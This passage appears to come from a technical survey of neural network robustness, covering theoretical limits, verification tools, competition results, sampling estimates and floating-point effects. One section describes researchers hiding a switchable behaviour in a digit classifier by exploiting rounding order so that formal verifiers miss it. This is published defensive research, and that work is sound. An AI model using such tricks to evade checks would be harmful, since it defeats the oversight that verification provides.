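Measuring robustness as a number avoids the impossibility theorem for yes-or-no robustness, but other theorems limit what values the number can take. The best known concern the robustness radius in high-dimensional spaces, where almost every input can be close to a misclassified one even if the network misclassifies few inputs.

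### How a few errors come close to most inputs

Suppose each coordinate of an input is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a network gets 1% of these inputs wrong. Then at least half of all inputs lie within an L2 distance of 2.33 of one that the network gets wrong, whatever the network and the number of dimensions.

It follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality for the normal distribution. Among sets containing the same share of inputs, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) grows least when we add all the points within a distance b of it. A half-space that contains 1% of the inputs starts 2.33 from the centre of the distribution. Moving its boundary inwards by 2.33 makes it cover half of the inputs, and moving it by another 2.33 makes it cover 99%. Errors arranged in any other way have at least as many inputs close to them.

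An input with 784 coordinates typically has a length of √784 = 28, so a distance of 2.33 is about 8% of its length. For a colour picture with 150,528 values, it is 0.6%. Higher accuracy helps little. If the network gets only one input in a million wrong, half of the inputs still lie within 4.75 of an error.

An error close to an input does not always mean that the network's label changes there, because the correct label may change instead. But the same reasoning works for any set of inputs, including the inputs to which the network does not give a particular label. If a label covers half of the normally distributed inputs, at most 4.6% of the inputs with that label can have a robustness radius above 2, however many dimensions the inputs have. The small example reaches this limit if its inputs are normally distributed with mean 6 and standard deviation 1, because 4.6% of the inputs above 6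 are also above 8.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a general version. It defines a concentration function α(b), the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. If the network's error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of the inputs lie within b of an error.

To prove this, suppose that at least half of the inputs were further than b from every error. By the definition of α, the errors could then make up at most α(b) of the inputs, which contradicts the assumption about the error rate. More than half of the inputs therefore lie within b of an error, and applying the definition to them shows that all but at most a share α(b₂) of the inputs lie within b + b₂ of an error.

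The theorem is only useful if α(b) falls quickly as b grows, a property called concentration of measure. For the normal distribution, α(b) is 1 − Φ(b), which gives the 2.33 above. Points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube also have this property, as do inputs with independent coordinates when distance is the number of coordinates that differ. If images have 784 independent pixels and the error rate is 1%, a bound that Mahloujifar and colleagues quote implies that changing 65 pixels can turn at least half of the images into errors.

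Neighbouring pixels in real images usually have similar values, so pixels are far from independent. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether real images are concentrated in this sense. They mention that the result could also apply to real images if a smooth function turns normal noise into realistic images. If this function never stretches distances by more than a factor of L, half of the images lie within 2.33L of an error, but this limit is weak when L is large.

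Concentration of measure limits the robustness radius but sets no comparable limit on the probability of robust behaviour. Random noise can be several times longer than the distance to the errors and still almost never reach them, as the earlier example of a flat boundary in 784 dimensions showed.

### Data that fill very little of the space

Real images may avoid the limit on the radius by occupying only small regions of the input space. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the data do so. (They also call such data "concentrated", although this is almost the opposite of a space where every large set is close to nearly everything.)

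For example, suppose a classifier gives a certain label throughout a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions. The label is robust to a range of 0.1 only in the inner ball of radius 0.9, which has 0.9⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻³⁶, of the volume. No other region inside a ball of radius 1 keeps a larger share of its volume. If the classifier is correct and robust on most images of a class, most of those images must therefore lie in this tiny inner ball. In general, if at most a share δ of inputs fail at a range ε, at least one class has at least a share 1 − δ of its inputs in a set of volume at most Ce^(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions and C is the volume of the region with that label.

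A robust classifier might not exist even if each class occupies a small region, because two classes might occupy the same one. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class lies mostly in its own region and few of its inputs are within 2ε of another class's region. Their proof closely resembles Yang and colleagues' proof for classes with a gap between them, but allows a few inputs to be too close to another class.

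In one of their examples, two classes lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. The distances of the first class's inputs from a chosen point are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. If the classifier's boundary is 0.1 from the point, 90% of the first class have a robustness radius above 0.01, however many dimensions the sphere has. Earlier theorems about errors on a sphere give no useful limit here because they depend on the maximum density of the data, which is infinite at the chosen point.

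Pal and colleagues infer that MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet images may occupy small regions, since people and certified networks recognise them fairly robustly. This seems plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Their proof shows only that a robust classifier exists, and finding one may be computationally hard. Even so, the proof means geometry alone does not force the radius to be small on real images.

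For the probability, a large number of dimensions can be an advantage. Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, studies networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions with flat sides and gives a single label throughout each region. A network with n units has at most n sides to each region. If noise moves an input by a length r in a random direction in d dimensions, the label stays the same with a probability of at least

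1 − n e^(−a²d/(2r²))

where a is the distance from the input to the nearest side of any region. For a network with a million units and a picture with 150,528 values, noise 50 times as long as a changes the label less than once in 10 million tries.

In practice, *a* may be tiny. It is the distance to the nearest point where the network's formula changes, even if the label doesn't, so it can be much smaller than the robustness radius. Kůrková describes the bound as falling only mildly with the number of units, but this assumes *a* is fixed, and more units usually mean more sides and a smaller *a*. Kůrková also notes that the proof does not extend to convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition. The result gives a guarantee for the probability of robust behaviour but no large lower bound on the radius.

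### When the correct label is itself uncertain

Some inputs have no single correct label. A blurred photograph may look like a cat but show the back of a dog, and nothing in the picture settles which it is. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on such data:

Bayes error = average over inputs x of (1 − the probability of the most likely label given x)

Suppose that inputs in the small example are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Every object above 6.5 is a stop sign, no object below 5.5 is one, and half of the objects between these values are. Any classifier gets half of the objects in this middle range wrong. The range contains a tenth of all inputs, so the Bayes error is 5%. The table shows the highest share of inputs that any classifier can get right under increasingly strict requirements. The network with its boundary at 6 reaches all four values.

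| Requirement | Highest possible share |
|---|---|
| The label is correct | 95% |
| The label is correct after uniform noise of up to 0.5 | 95% |
| The label is correct and stays the same within 0.5 | 90% |
| The label is correct for every object that could occur within 0.5 | 80% |

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) proves a limit for the strictest of these requirements. No classifier can meet it at an input with two possible correct labels, because any prediction is wrong for at least one of them. With K classes, the share of inputs where the classifier fails the requirement is therefore at least K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error. In the example, this minimum is 10%, and the inputs within 0.5 of those with uncertain labels add another 10%.

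Zhang and Sun also estimate a limit for robust accuracy, which is based on the weaker requirement in the third row of the table. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity range of 2/255, they put the highest possible certified robust accuracy at 67.49%. The best methods raised the actual figure from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. On Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, a network with certified training reached 84.24% at a range of 0.15, close to the estimated limit of 85.72%.

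These estimates are less certain than the theorem. The calculation counts the range twice, because it blurs the data by the range and then requires the blurred inputs to be robust over the same range. If every stop sign has the value 6.5 and every other object has the value 5.5, a boundary at 6 is correct and robust on all of them for a range of 0.4, but the formula gives a limit of 75%. The calculated limit can therefore be too low when the classes are separate. For real images, Zhang and Sun also had to estimate the distribution from a sample, using a method that smooths the data. The 67.49% figure is safer to treat as a rough estimate than as a proven ceiling.

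Yang and colleagues' measurements also raise doubts about such a low limit. They found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are at least 0.21 apart, while 2/255 is only about 0.008. Zhang and Sun reply that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, and that human annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled. But Zhang and Sun report Bayes errors of only 3.1% to 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, so most of the estimated loss must come from the robustness requirement and how they model it.

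The strictest requirement, which takes account of every label in the neighbourhood, is extremely demanding. The same networks score much lower under it.

| Dataset | Label stays the same | Label is correct throughout the range |
|---|---|---|
| Moons | 84.24% | almost 0% |
| Fashion MNIST | 73.78% | 41.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.12% | 54.26% |

Zhang and Sun suggest that such large drops may be a reason to rethink the definition of robustness.

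Overlapping classes limit both the radius and the probability, but only for networks that also have to be accurate. A network that always gives the same label has an infinite radius and a probability of 1. For accurate networks, the limit on the probability can be much milder than the limit on the radius, as the second row of the first table shows. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for high-dimensional data. In the settings it analyses, requiring robustness to all changes reduces accuracy compared with the best possible classifier, but requiring robustness to most random changes does not reduce it.

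### Stable networks that training may not find

Even when an accurate and robust network exists, training may produce a different one. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, prove that for certain tasks this is unavoidable if engineers fix the size of the network before seeing how much data there is. Given enough data from suitable distributions, the following three statements hold together with high probability:

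1. Some network of the chosen size labels all the training and test inputs correctly.
2. Every such network has at least q of these inputs on which a change smaller than ε, to at most two coordinates, produces a wrong label.
3. A network of a different size labels all these inputs correctly and is robust on them within a small positive range.

Anyone can choose q and ε in advance, with ε as small as they like. The same small change works for all q inputs.

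An earlier version of the paper, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), describes the construction. The correct label depends on the first coordinate and alternates in stripes that narrow towards zero, for instance "no" from 1/2 to 1, "yes" from 1/3 to 1/2 and "no" from 1/4 to 1/3. In the data, the second coordinate is a tiny number δ on every "yes" input and zero on every "no" input. A small network can get every label right using only the second coordinate, but then a change of size δ alters the label it gives. To use the stripes instead, the network must switch its output many times along the first coordinate, and a network of fixed size can do this only a limited number of times.

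How much data the theorem needs depends on the size of the network. If the hidden layers have N₁, N₂, … units, the number of inputs must be at least

C [q (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…]^(3/2)

for some constant C. With one hidden layer of 1,000 units and q = 1, this is about 32,000 times C. With ten such layers it is about 10⁴⁵ times C, so unless C is extremely small, no real dataset is large enough for the theorem to apply to a deep network of this kind. The guaranteed range of the stable network is also minute. For 1,000 training inputs, a permitted failure probability of 10% and C = 1, it is 10⁻¹⁶.

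Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no training method, including adversarial training, can remove the instability if the network's size is fixed. This is correct for the tasks they construct, but they do not show that recognising road signs is such a task. Their theorem limits the robustness radius at some inputs, but it leaves the probability of robust behaviour unrestricted because it establishes only that harmful changes exist, not how often a random change would be harmful.

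They also prove that, for some training sets, a network of the chosen size fits the data perfectly, yet no randomised algorithm can compute its outputs on those data, even roughly, with a probability better than one half. The algorithm may request each training input to any finite accuracy but never receives its exact value. The striped data suggest why this matters, since a small network can fit them if δ is positive but not if δ is zero, and an algorithm with only approximate inputs may be unable to distinguish the two cases. This result is about fitting the training data, so it limits neither the radius nor the probability.

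### Stable and unstable networks with the same test results

Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, show that choosing the right size of network does not guarantee robustness. They construct data for which two networks of the same size both label every training and test input correctly, but one is robust on all of these inputs while the other is unstable on nearly half of them. With 10,000 inputs, for example, the probability that at least 4,800 are unstable is above 99.9%.

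The unstable network places its decision boundary exactly on some of the data. These inputs are the corners of a cube, and the network assigns one label inside the cube and another outside it. A small random change to a corner keeps its label only if it moves every coordinate inwards, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ in n dimensions. These inputs therefore have a robustness radius of zero and, when n is large, almost no chance of keeping their label. A slightly larger cube would make the same inputs robust.

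In a simpler case, each input is a single number, which is 7 for every stop sign and 5 for every other object. The rules "at least 7" and "above 6" both identify stop signs with perfect accuracy. At the input 7, the robustness radius is zero under the first rule and 1 under the second. Ordinary training only counts errors on the data, so it scores the two rules equally.

The weights of the stable and unstable networks can also be arbitrarily close together. This is less significant than it sounds, because in the construction one can shrink the weights without changing any labels, which also brings the two networks' weights closer together. The theorem shows that the error count cannot rule out the unstable network, but not that training usually finds it. Either the radius or the probability would reveal the difference between the networks at the sampled inputs, so this part of the result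 is a reason to measure robustness rather than a limit on measuring it.

The limit comes from untested inputs, because for some distributions a network is robust on every input tested so far but unstable on a future one. With 20 dimensions, the failure can be confined to about one input in two million, and 10,000 tests will miss it more than 99% of the time. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that minimising the risk requires certifying the network on a dataset whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

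However, a failure that this many tests miss is probably rare, so a sample can support the claim that few inputs are fragile, but it cannot show that none are. This applies to both the radius and the probability, since either can be high on every tested input and low on an untested one.

### Learning robustness from examples

Learning theory gives another reason why training may fail. A learner sees some examples and then chooses a classifier from a given set. The VC dimension of this set, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. For instance, suppose each classifier labels numbers above some threshold as stop signs. This set has a VC dimension of 1. The input 7 can get either label, depending on the threshold, but no threshold makes 3 a stop sign without also making 7 one.

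If a set of classifiers has finite VC dimension, a learner with enough examples can get close to the lowest error rate in the set by picking the classifier that makes the fewest errors on those examples. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) starts from a 2019 result by Montasser and colleagues that this does not hold for worst-case robustness. A proper learner, which must return a classifier from the set, may fail to find a robust one however many examples it sees.

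Robustness may be easier to learn if a network must label an input correctly under most changes rather than all of them. Robey and colleagues count an input as a failure only if a random change produces a wrong label with probability above a tolerance ρ, so the probability of a correct label must be at least 1 − ρ. They state that learning to meet this requirement takes no more examples than ordinary learning, while learning to be correct under every change can take arbitrarily many. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this statement.

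Raman and colleagues prove that for every ρ from 0 up to but not including 1, there is a set of classifiers with a VC dimension of at most 1 from which no proper learner can reliably learn to meet the pass mark. The noise in their proof is uniform within a fixed range.

The difficulty comes from the pass mark ρ, the largest share of changes to an input after which a classifier may give a wrong label. In an example with ρ = 0.1 and ten inputs that are far apart, every classifier in the set gives a wrong label after exactly 10% of the changes to each input, which by itself is just good enough to pass. On some inputs, a classifier also gives a wrong label on an extra patch containing less than 0.09% of the changes, so it fails. These patches differ between classifiers and never overlap, which keeps the VC dimension low. But the set contains every possible pattern of passes and failures on the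 ten inputs, so a classifier's results on some inputs cannot be used to predict its results on the rest.

Raman and colleagues also show that one way to remove the obstacle is to replace the sharp pass mark with a gradual penalty, such as the probability of a wrong label divided by ρ, capped at 1. With ρ = 0.1, a failure probability of 5% counts as half a failure, while 10% and 10.05% both count as a full failure. For any such gradual penalty, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning by minimising the average penalty on the examples. Their bound on the number of examples grows roughly as 1/ρ², so reducing ρ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it about a hundredfold.

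Another way is to keep the test tolerance the same but train with a stricter one. A learner that trains with a tolerance of 5% can do almost as well at 10% as the best classifier in the set does at 5%. The bound on the number of training examples needed grows as the two tolerances get closer.

A learner can also train against the worst change in the range. With enough examples, its classifier will miss the pass mark on a share of inputs that is at most slightly above the lowest worst-case failure rate of any classifier in the set. This holds for every noise distribution within the range, so the learner does not need to know the noise in advance. This may help explain why adversarial training protected networks so well against random noise in the *PRBench* comparison. But the guarantee is weak if the best classifier in the set fails the worst-case test on many inputs.

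Proper learning can therefore fail when every change within a fixed radius must leave the label correct, or when the probability of a correct label must exceed a sharp threshold. Proper learners can still maximise the average probability of a correct label whenever the VC dimension is finite.

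## Whether the two numbers can be obtained for real networks

In the small example, the radius and the probability follow from the position of the boundary at 6. Nobody knows where the boundary of a network with millions of weights lies, so programs compute bounds on the two numbers instead. Some bounds are proven, others hold with a stated confidence, and some results are only estimates.

### Attacks give upper bounds and proofs give lower bounds

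An attack searches for a nearby input on which the network does not show the behaviour. Finding one at a distance of 3 shows that the robustness radius is at most 3. A verifier tries to prove that no such input exists within a given distance. If it succeeds for a distance of 1, the radius is at least 1.

Binary search narrows the gap by testing the range halfway between the two bounds. At the input 8, a test of range 2 finds the failure at 6, and tests of 1.5 and 1.75 prove that there are no failures within those ranges, so the radius lies between 1.75 and 2. Each test halves the gap, so ten tests would reduce it from 2 to about 0.002. If the verifier can neither find a failure nor prove there is none in the time available, the gap remains.

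Many attacks use projected gradient descent. The program works out which small change lowers the score of the current label fastest, makes that change, moves the input back if it has left the permitted range, and repeats. The following tiny network shows how this can go wrong. It has three rectified linear units (ReLUs):

h₁ = ReLU(x − 5), h₂ = ReLU(x − 8), h₃ = ReLU(x − 8.5)

score = h₁ − 4h₂ + 4h₃ − 1

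The network outputs "stop sign" when the score is positive, which happens exactly when x exceeds 6, so it gives the same labels as the small example. As x increases, the score rises from 0 at 6 to 2 at 8, drops to 0.5 at 8.5, and then rises again. An attack that starts at 9 follows the falling score to 8.5 and stops there, so it misses the failures at 6 and below. Starting from several random points helps, because an attack that starts anywhere between 6 and 8 follows the score down to 6.

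A failed attack therefore proves nothing about the radius. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of 60 tasks, some with failures deliberately hidden from projected gradient descent. The best tool found failures in 45 of them, while a simple tool that relies on projected gradient descent to find failures found none.

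### A proof for the tiny network

To show that the radius at 8 is at least 1, a verifier has to prove that the score stays positive for every x from 7 to 9. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest value of each unit in turn. Here h₁ lies between 2 and 4, h₂ between 0 and 1, and h₃ between 0 and 0.5. The lowest score that these values allow is

2 − 4 × 1 + 4 × 0 − 1 = −3

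This bound is negative, so the proof fails even though the true lowest score is 0.5. The bound is too low because it combines h₁ = 2, which occurs only at x = 7, with h₂ = 1, which occurs only at x = 9.

Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping each unit as a formula in x. Over this range, h₁ is exactly x − 5. The unit h₂ bends at 8, so the verifier replaces it with a straight line that never lies below it, (x − 7)/2. Since h₃ raises the score, the verifier needs a line that never lies above it. Any line a(x − 8.5) with a slope a between 0 and 1 will do. The score is then at least

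(x − 5) − 2(x − 7) + 4a(x − 8.5) − 1 = 8 − x + 4a(x − 8.5)

With a = 0, this bound falls to −1 at x = 9. The best slope is a = 1/4, which gives −0.5 for every x. This is much better than −3 but still not a proof.

Branch and bound splits the problem into easier parts. One natural split is at 8, where h₂ switches on.

- From 7 to 8, both h₂ and h₃ are zero, so the score is x − 6, which is at least 1.
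- From 8 to 9, h₂ is exactly x − 8, so the score is at least 26 − 3x + 4a(x − 8.5). With a = 3/4, this equals 0.5 for every x.

The score is positive in both parts, which completes the proof. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting the parts it cannot settle. Once it has fixed every ReLU as on or off, the score is a linear formula, so the method always reaches an answer eventually. But k undecided ReLUs can produce 2ᵏ parts, which is about 10¹⁵ for k = 50. Branch and bound is practical only when the linear bounds settle most parts early.

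### What verifiers settled in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verifiers every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a range of inputs, a required output and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year and seven tools competed on 16 regular and nine extended sets of tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and automatically searches for the best slopes for those bounds.

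α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, against 12 other tools. The regular track had 3,373 tasks on 467 networks, and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the tasks, or 94%. It proved the required property in 1,982 tasks and found a counterexample, an input that violates the property, in the other 1,182. The program in second place settled 3,108 tasks. Its developers had created it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8.

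The overall figure overstates what the field can do, because almost a third of the tasks involve small networks, with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. The table shows the winner's results on some of the other sets.

| Task set | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
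| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of a task depends on more than the network's size. The largest network has the best results, but some of its tasks allow changes to only a single pixel. Vision transformers, a newer design for image recognition, have more complicated units than ReLUs. The winner left more than a third of their tasks unsettled, even though the networks are tiny. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these tasks. That result is hard to check, because the organisers penalise a false proof only if someone produces a counterexample, and the designers of this set had removed most tasks with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

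No tool proved robustness for any of the traffic-sign tasks. These tasks cover nine images, each with five ranges, and three networks that restrict most or all of their weights to +1 or −1. A manufacturer using such a network would get an upper bound on the radius from most of these tasks, but no positive lower bound from any of them.

Unsettled checks can also leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues include six networks that engineers had trained to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN, limited to 1,000 seconds per image, left 2,994 of 60,000 checks unsettled, and these alone took about 830 hours. The following results are for two of the networks, which classify CIFAR-10 images, at an L-infinity range of 2/255.

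| Network | Correct without changes | Proved robust | Unsettled | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The standard network has more proofs, but the wider one could still have the higher robust accuracy.

### Why some checks take so long

No known method is fast on every ReLU network, and complexity theory suggests that none exists. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) explains that checking a fixed range is co-NP-complete for these networks. A yes-or-no question is in co-NP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is co-NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other question in co-NP.

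If a network is not robust, the short proof is a list of which ReLUs are on at some failing input. With that list fixed, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming quickly finds a failure. The hard part is finding the right list among up to 2ᵏ possibilities for k ReLUs.

To show that the question is hard, researchers turn logic puzzles into networks. The inputs stand for variables that are true (1) or false (0), and the puzzle is to satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Wurm gives a network that counts the satisfied clauses. Rounding an input such as 0.4 to 0 or 1 never lowers the score, so values in between cannot raise the maximum. Proving that the score always stays below the number of clauses is therefore the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

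This describes the hardest cases. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 100 networks built from puzzles of this kind, which had up to 100 variables. However, the hard cases do not depend on carefully chosen weights. Wurm cites Soltanalian's result that adding random noise to every weight does not make exact verification fast on average, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP, the counterpart of co-NP in which every "yes" answer has a short proof.

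Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether the share of failures stays below a limit is PP-complete. PP is the class of questions that ask whether most possibilities pass a test that is quick to run. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, uses a logic circuit to show how PP differs from NP. The model question for NP is whether any input makes the circuit output 1, while for PP it is whether most inputs do. PP contains both NP and co-NP, so in the worst case the question about the probability is at least as hard as the one about the radius. Calculating the exact share of failures is harder than deciding whether it stays below a limit.

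Anyone can estimate the share by sampling, even though comparing it exactly with a limit is PP-complete. The hard cases are those where the true share is extremely close to the limit. For example, no realistic sample can distinguish a network that fails on exactly half of 2¹⁰⁰ inputs from one that fails on half of them plus one. Engineers rarely need to make this distinction, so PP-completeness is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds.

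Some lower bounds on verification time assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that 3-SAT, the logic puzzle with three variables per clause, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), describes this refutation, and Anthropic (2026) published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. These lower bounds are therefore no longer supported. The completeness results do not depend on the hypothesis, because they only compare the difficulty of problems with each other. Neither refutation provides a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, so verification can still be slow.

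### Estimating the probability by sampling

The simplest way to estimate the probability of robust behaviour is to add random noise to an input many times and count how often the behaviour disappears. If the failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. Showing with this confidence that random noise changes a label less than once in a million trials therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

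Each trial runs the network once, so the running time depends on the number of pixels and weights, although the number of trials does not. Cohen and colleagues' smoothing program ran a network on about 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture in 110 seconds. At that speed, three million copies would take 55 minutes.

Measuring a small probability of failure takes more trials than bounding it. The typical relative error of an estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, which means about 100 million trials if the probability of failure is one in a million.

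Huang and colleagues use sampling to test whether the share of failures is below a limit ε. With a limit of 0.001 and 10,000 copies, a network exactly at the limit fails ten times on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2. If the test accepts only networks with at most four failures, a network at the limit passes about 3% of the time. Their printed formula for this cut-off uses ε(1 − ε), apparently by mistake, instead of the standard deviation of a single trial, √(ε(1 − ε)). In this example, it would allow up to nine failures, and a network at the limit would pass nearly half of the time.

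Two of the verifiers in VNN-COMP 2026, NNV and n2v, use sampling in a statistical method for networks that are too large for their other methods. The method's guarantees hold only with a certain probability.

### Reaching rarer failures in stages

At the input 11 in the small example, normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 has about a three in ten million chance of causing a failure, so plain sampling would need millions of trials to see even one failure. Multilevel splitting estimates a very small probability like this as a product of larger ones. Webb and colleagues used it in 2019 to estimate the measure of robustness they introduced.

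The method starts with 1,000 noisy copies and finds the level that the lowest tenth of them reach, which is about 9.72. It discards the rest and makes 1,000 new copies from the lowest tenth by shifting them at random. It accepts only shifts that stay below the level, and chooses among them so that the copies are spread as the original noise would be there. It then repeats the process. The next levels are about 8.67, 7.91, 7.28, 6.74 and 6.25, each reached by a tenth of the copies at the level before. Of the last 1,000 copies, about 287 are at 6 or below. The estimate is

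0.1⁶ × 0.287 ≈ 0.0000003

If all the copies were independent, the typical error would be about a quarter of the true value, and plain sampling would need around 60 million trials to match that accuracy. Multilevel splitting uses seven sets of 1,000 copies, but each new copy may need many shifts to become nearly independent of the copy it came from. With 20 shifts each, the total is about 120,000 runs of the network.

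For images, the distance from a copy to the boundary is unknown, so the program uses the network's score to set the levels. This can fail in the same way as an attack. In the tiny ReLU network, copies that start near 11 would gather around 8.5, where the score has a low point of 0.5. To reach a lower score, they would have to jump to below 6.5. If the shifts are too short for this, the program will report a failure probability far below the true one. A bound of 3/n from plain sampling avoids this problem because it holds wherever the failures are.

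### Proving bounds on the probability

The linear bounds that verifiers calculate can also bound the probability. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, point out that the label stays the same wherever the lower bound on the score is positive. Because this bound is linear, the probability that it is positive is easy to calculate or bound for common kinds of noise. An upper bound on the score gives an upper bound on the probability in the same way.

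In the tiny network, the lower bound between 7 and 9 was 8 − x when a = 0. This is positive below 8, so the label at 8 stays the same under uniform noise of up to 1 with a probability of at least 0.5, though the true probability is 1. The slope a = 1/4, which gave the best worst-case bound, gives a lower bound of −0.5 everywhere, so we can't conclude anything about the probability from it.

These bounds take almost no extra time to compute once a verifier has run. But in Weng and colleagues' experiments, accepting a failure probability of 0.01% increased the certified range by at most 78.9% for small networks and 32.8% for large ones. With a tolerance of 0.1%, Huang and colleagues' sampling test accepted ranges about nine times as large as those a verifier could prove. The comparison is rough because the networks and tolerances differ, but it suggests that sampling can support much larger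 ranges than these proofs can.

Branch and bound tightens the bounds by counting. At the input 8 with uniform noise of up to 3, the disturbed inputs run from 5 to 11, and the true probability is 5/6, or 0.833. A program that does not know the boundary can split this interval into four equal parts and calculate linear bounds for each. It can prove that the label survives everywhere in the upper three parts, but it cannot settle the part from 5 to 6.5. The probability is therefore between 0.75 and 1. The program then keeps halving the unsettled part:

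| Unsettled part | Probability is at least | Probability is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5.75 to 6.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 5.75 to 6.125 | 0.8125 | 0.875 |

With one input, only the part that contains the boundary is left over. With two inputs, the boundary is a curve, and halving the sides of the parts roughly doubles the number of parts it passes through. With n inputs, each halving multiplies this number by about 2ⁿ⁻¹. The factor is 16 for the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, but 2⁷⁸³ for images with 784 pixels, which makes the method infeasible for them. The program could split on ReLUs instead of pixels, but it would then have to calculate the volumes of irregular regions with many sides, which is also very hard in high dimensions.

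### When the computer rounds

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round, so the result can depend on the order of the calculation. A standard 64-bit number has about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) can leave it unchanged. Then 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Software often reorders sums to save time, and the order depends on the processor and on how many images are processed at once.

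Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity show in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that someone could exploit this to deceive a verifier. They added sums like these to a network that classifies handwritten digits, so that the rounded result switched a hidden behaviour on or off. One version labelled 98.11% of test digits correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but 0.11% when the same processor handled them one at a time.

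The team then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 digits. All ten detected the hidden behaviour in this version, but all ten missed it in two others. One gets most digits right with 64-bit numbers and almost all wrong with 32-bit ones, or the reverse. In the other, only a few unusual orders of addition trigger the behaviour, although none of the eight systems the team tried used such an order.

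Some verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which gives correct limits for the exact network, but Szász and colleagues prove that the deployed network can still fall outside these limits if it adds the numbers in a different order. They suggest restricting verification to systems with a fixed order and precision, so that the verifier can follow the same steps. This seems feasible for a car, whose manufacturer chooses the hardware, but less so for software that has to run on many kinds of computer.

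Szász and colleagues sabotaged their networks, so their results do not show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. They translated small networks from an earlier VNN-COMP into C code and reran the known counterexamples. At least one still worked in 206 of the 208 tasks that had a counterexample. Rounding therefore rarely removed a failure, but the test could not reveal failures that rounding had added.

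Manino and colleagues also tried to verify the software itself, using eight general-purpose programs that check C code. Their 912 tasks range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. One task concerns SoftSign, a function that never decreases when calculated exactly:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

With 32-bit numbers, its value at 15 is 0.9375, but at 15.000003 it is 0.93749994, which is slightly lower.

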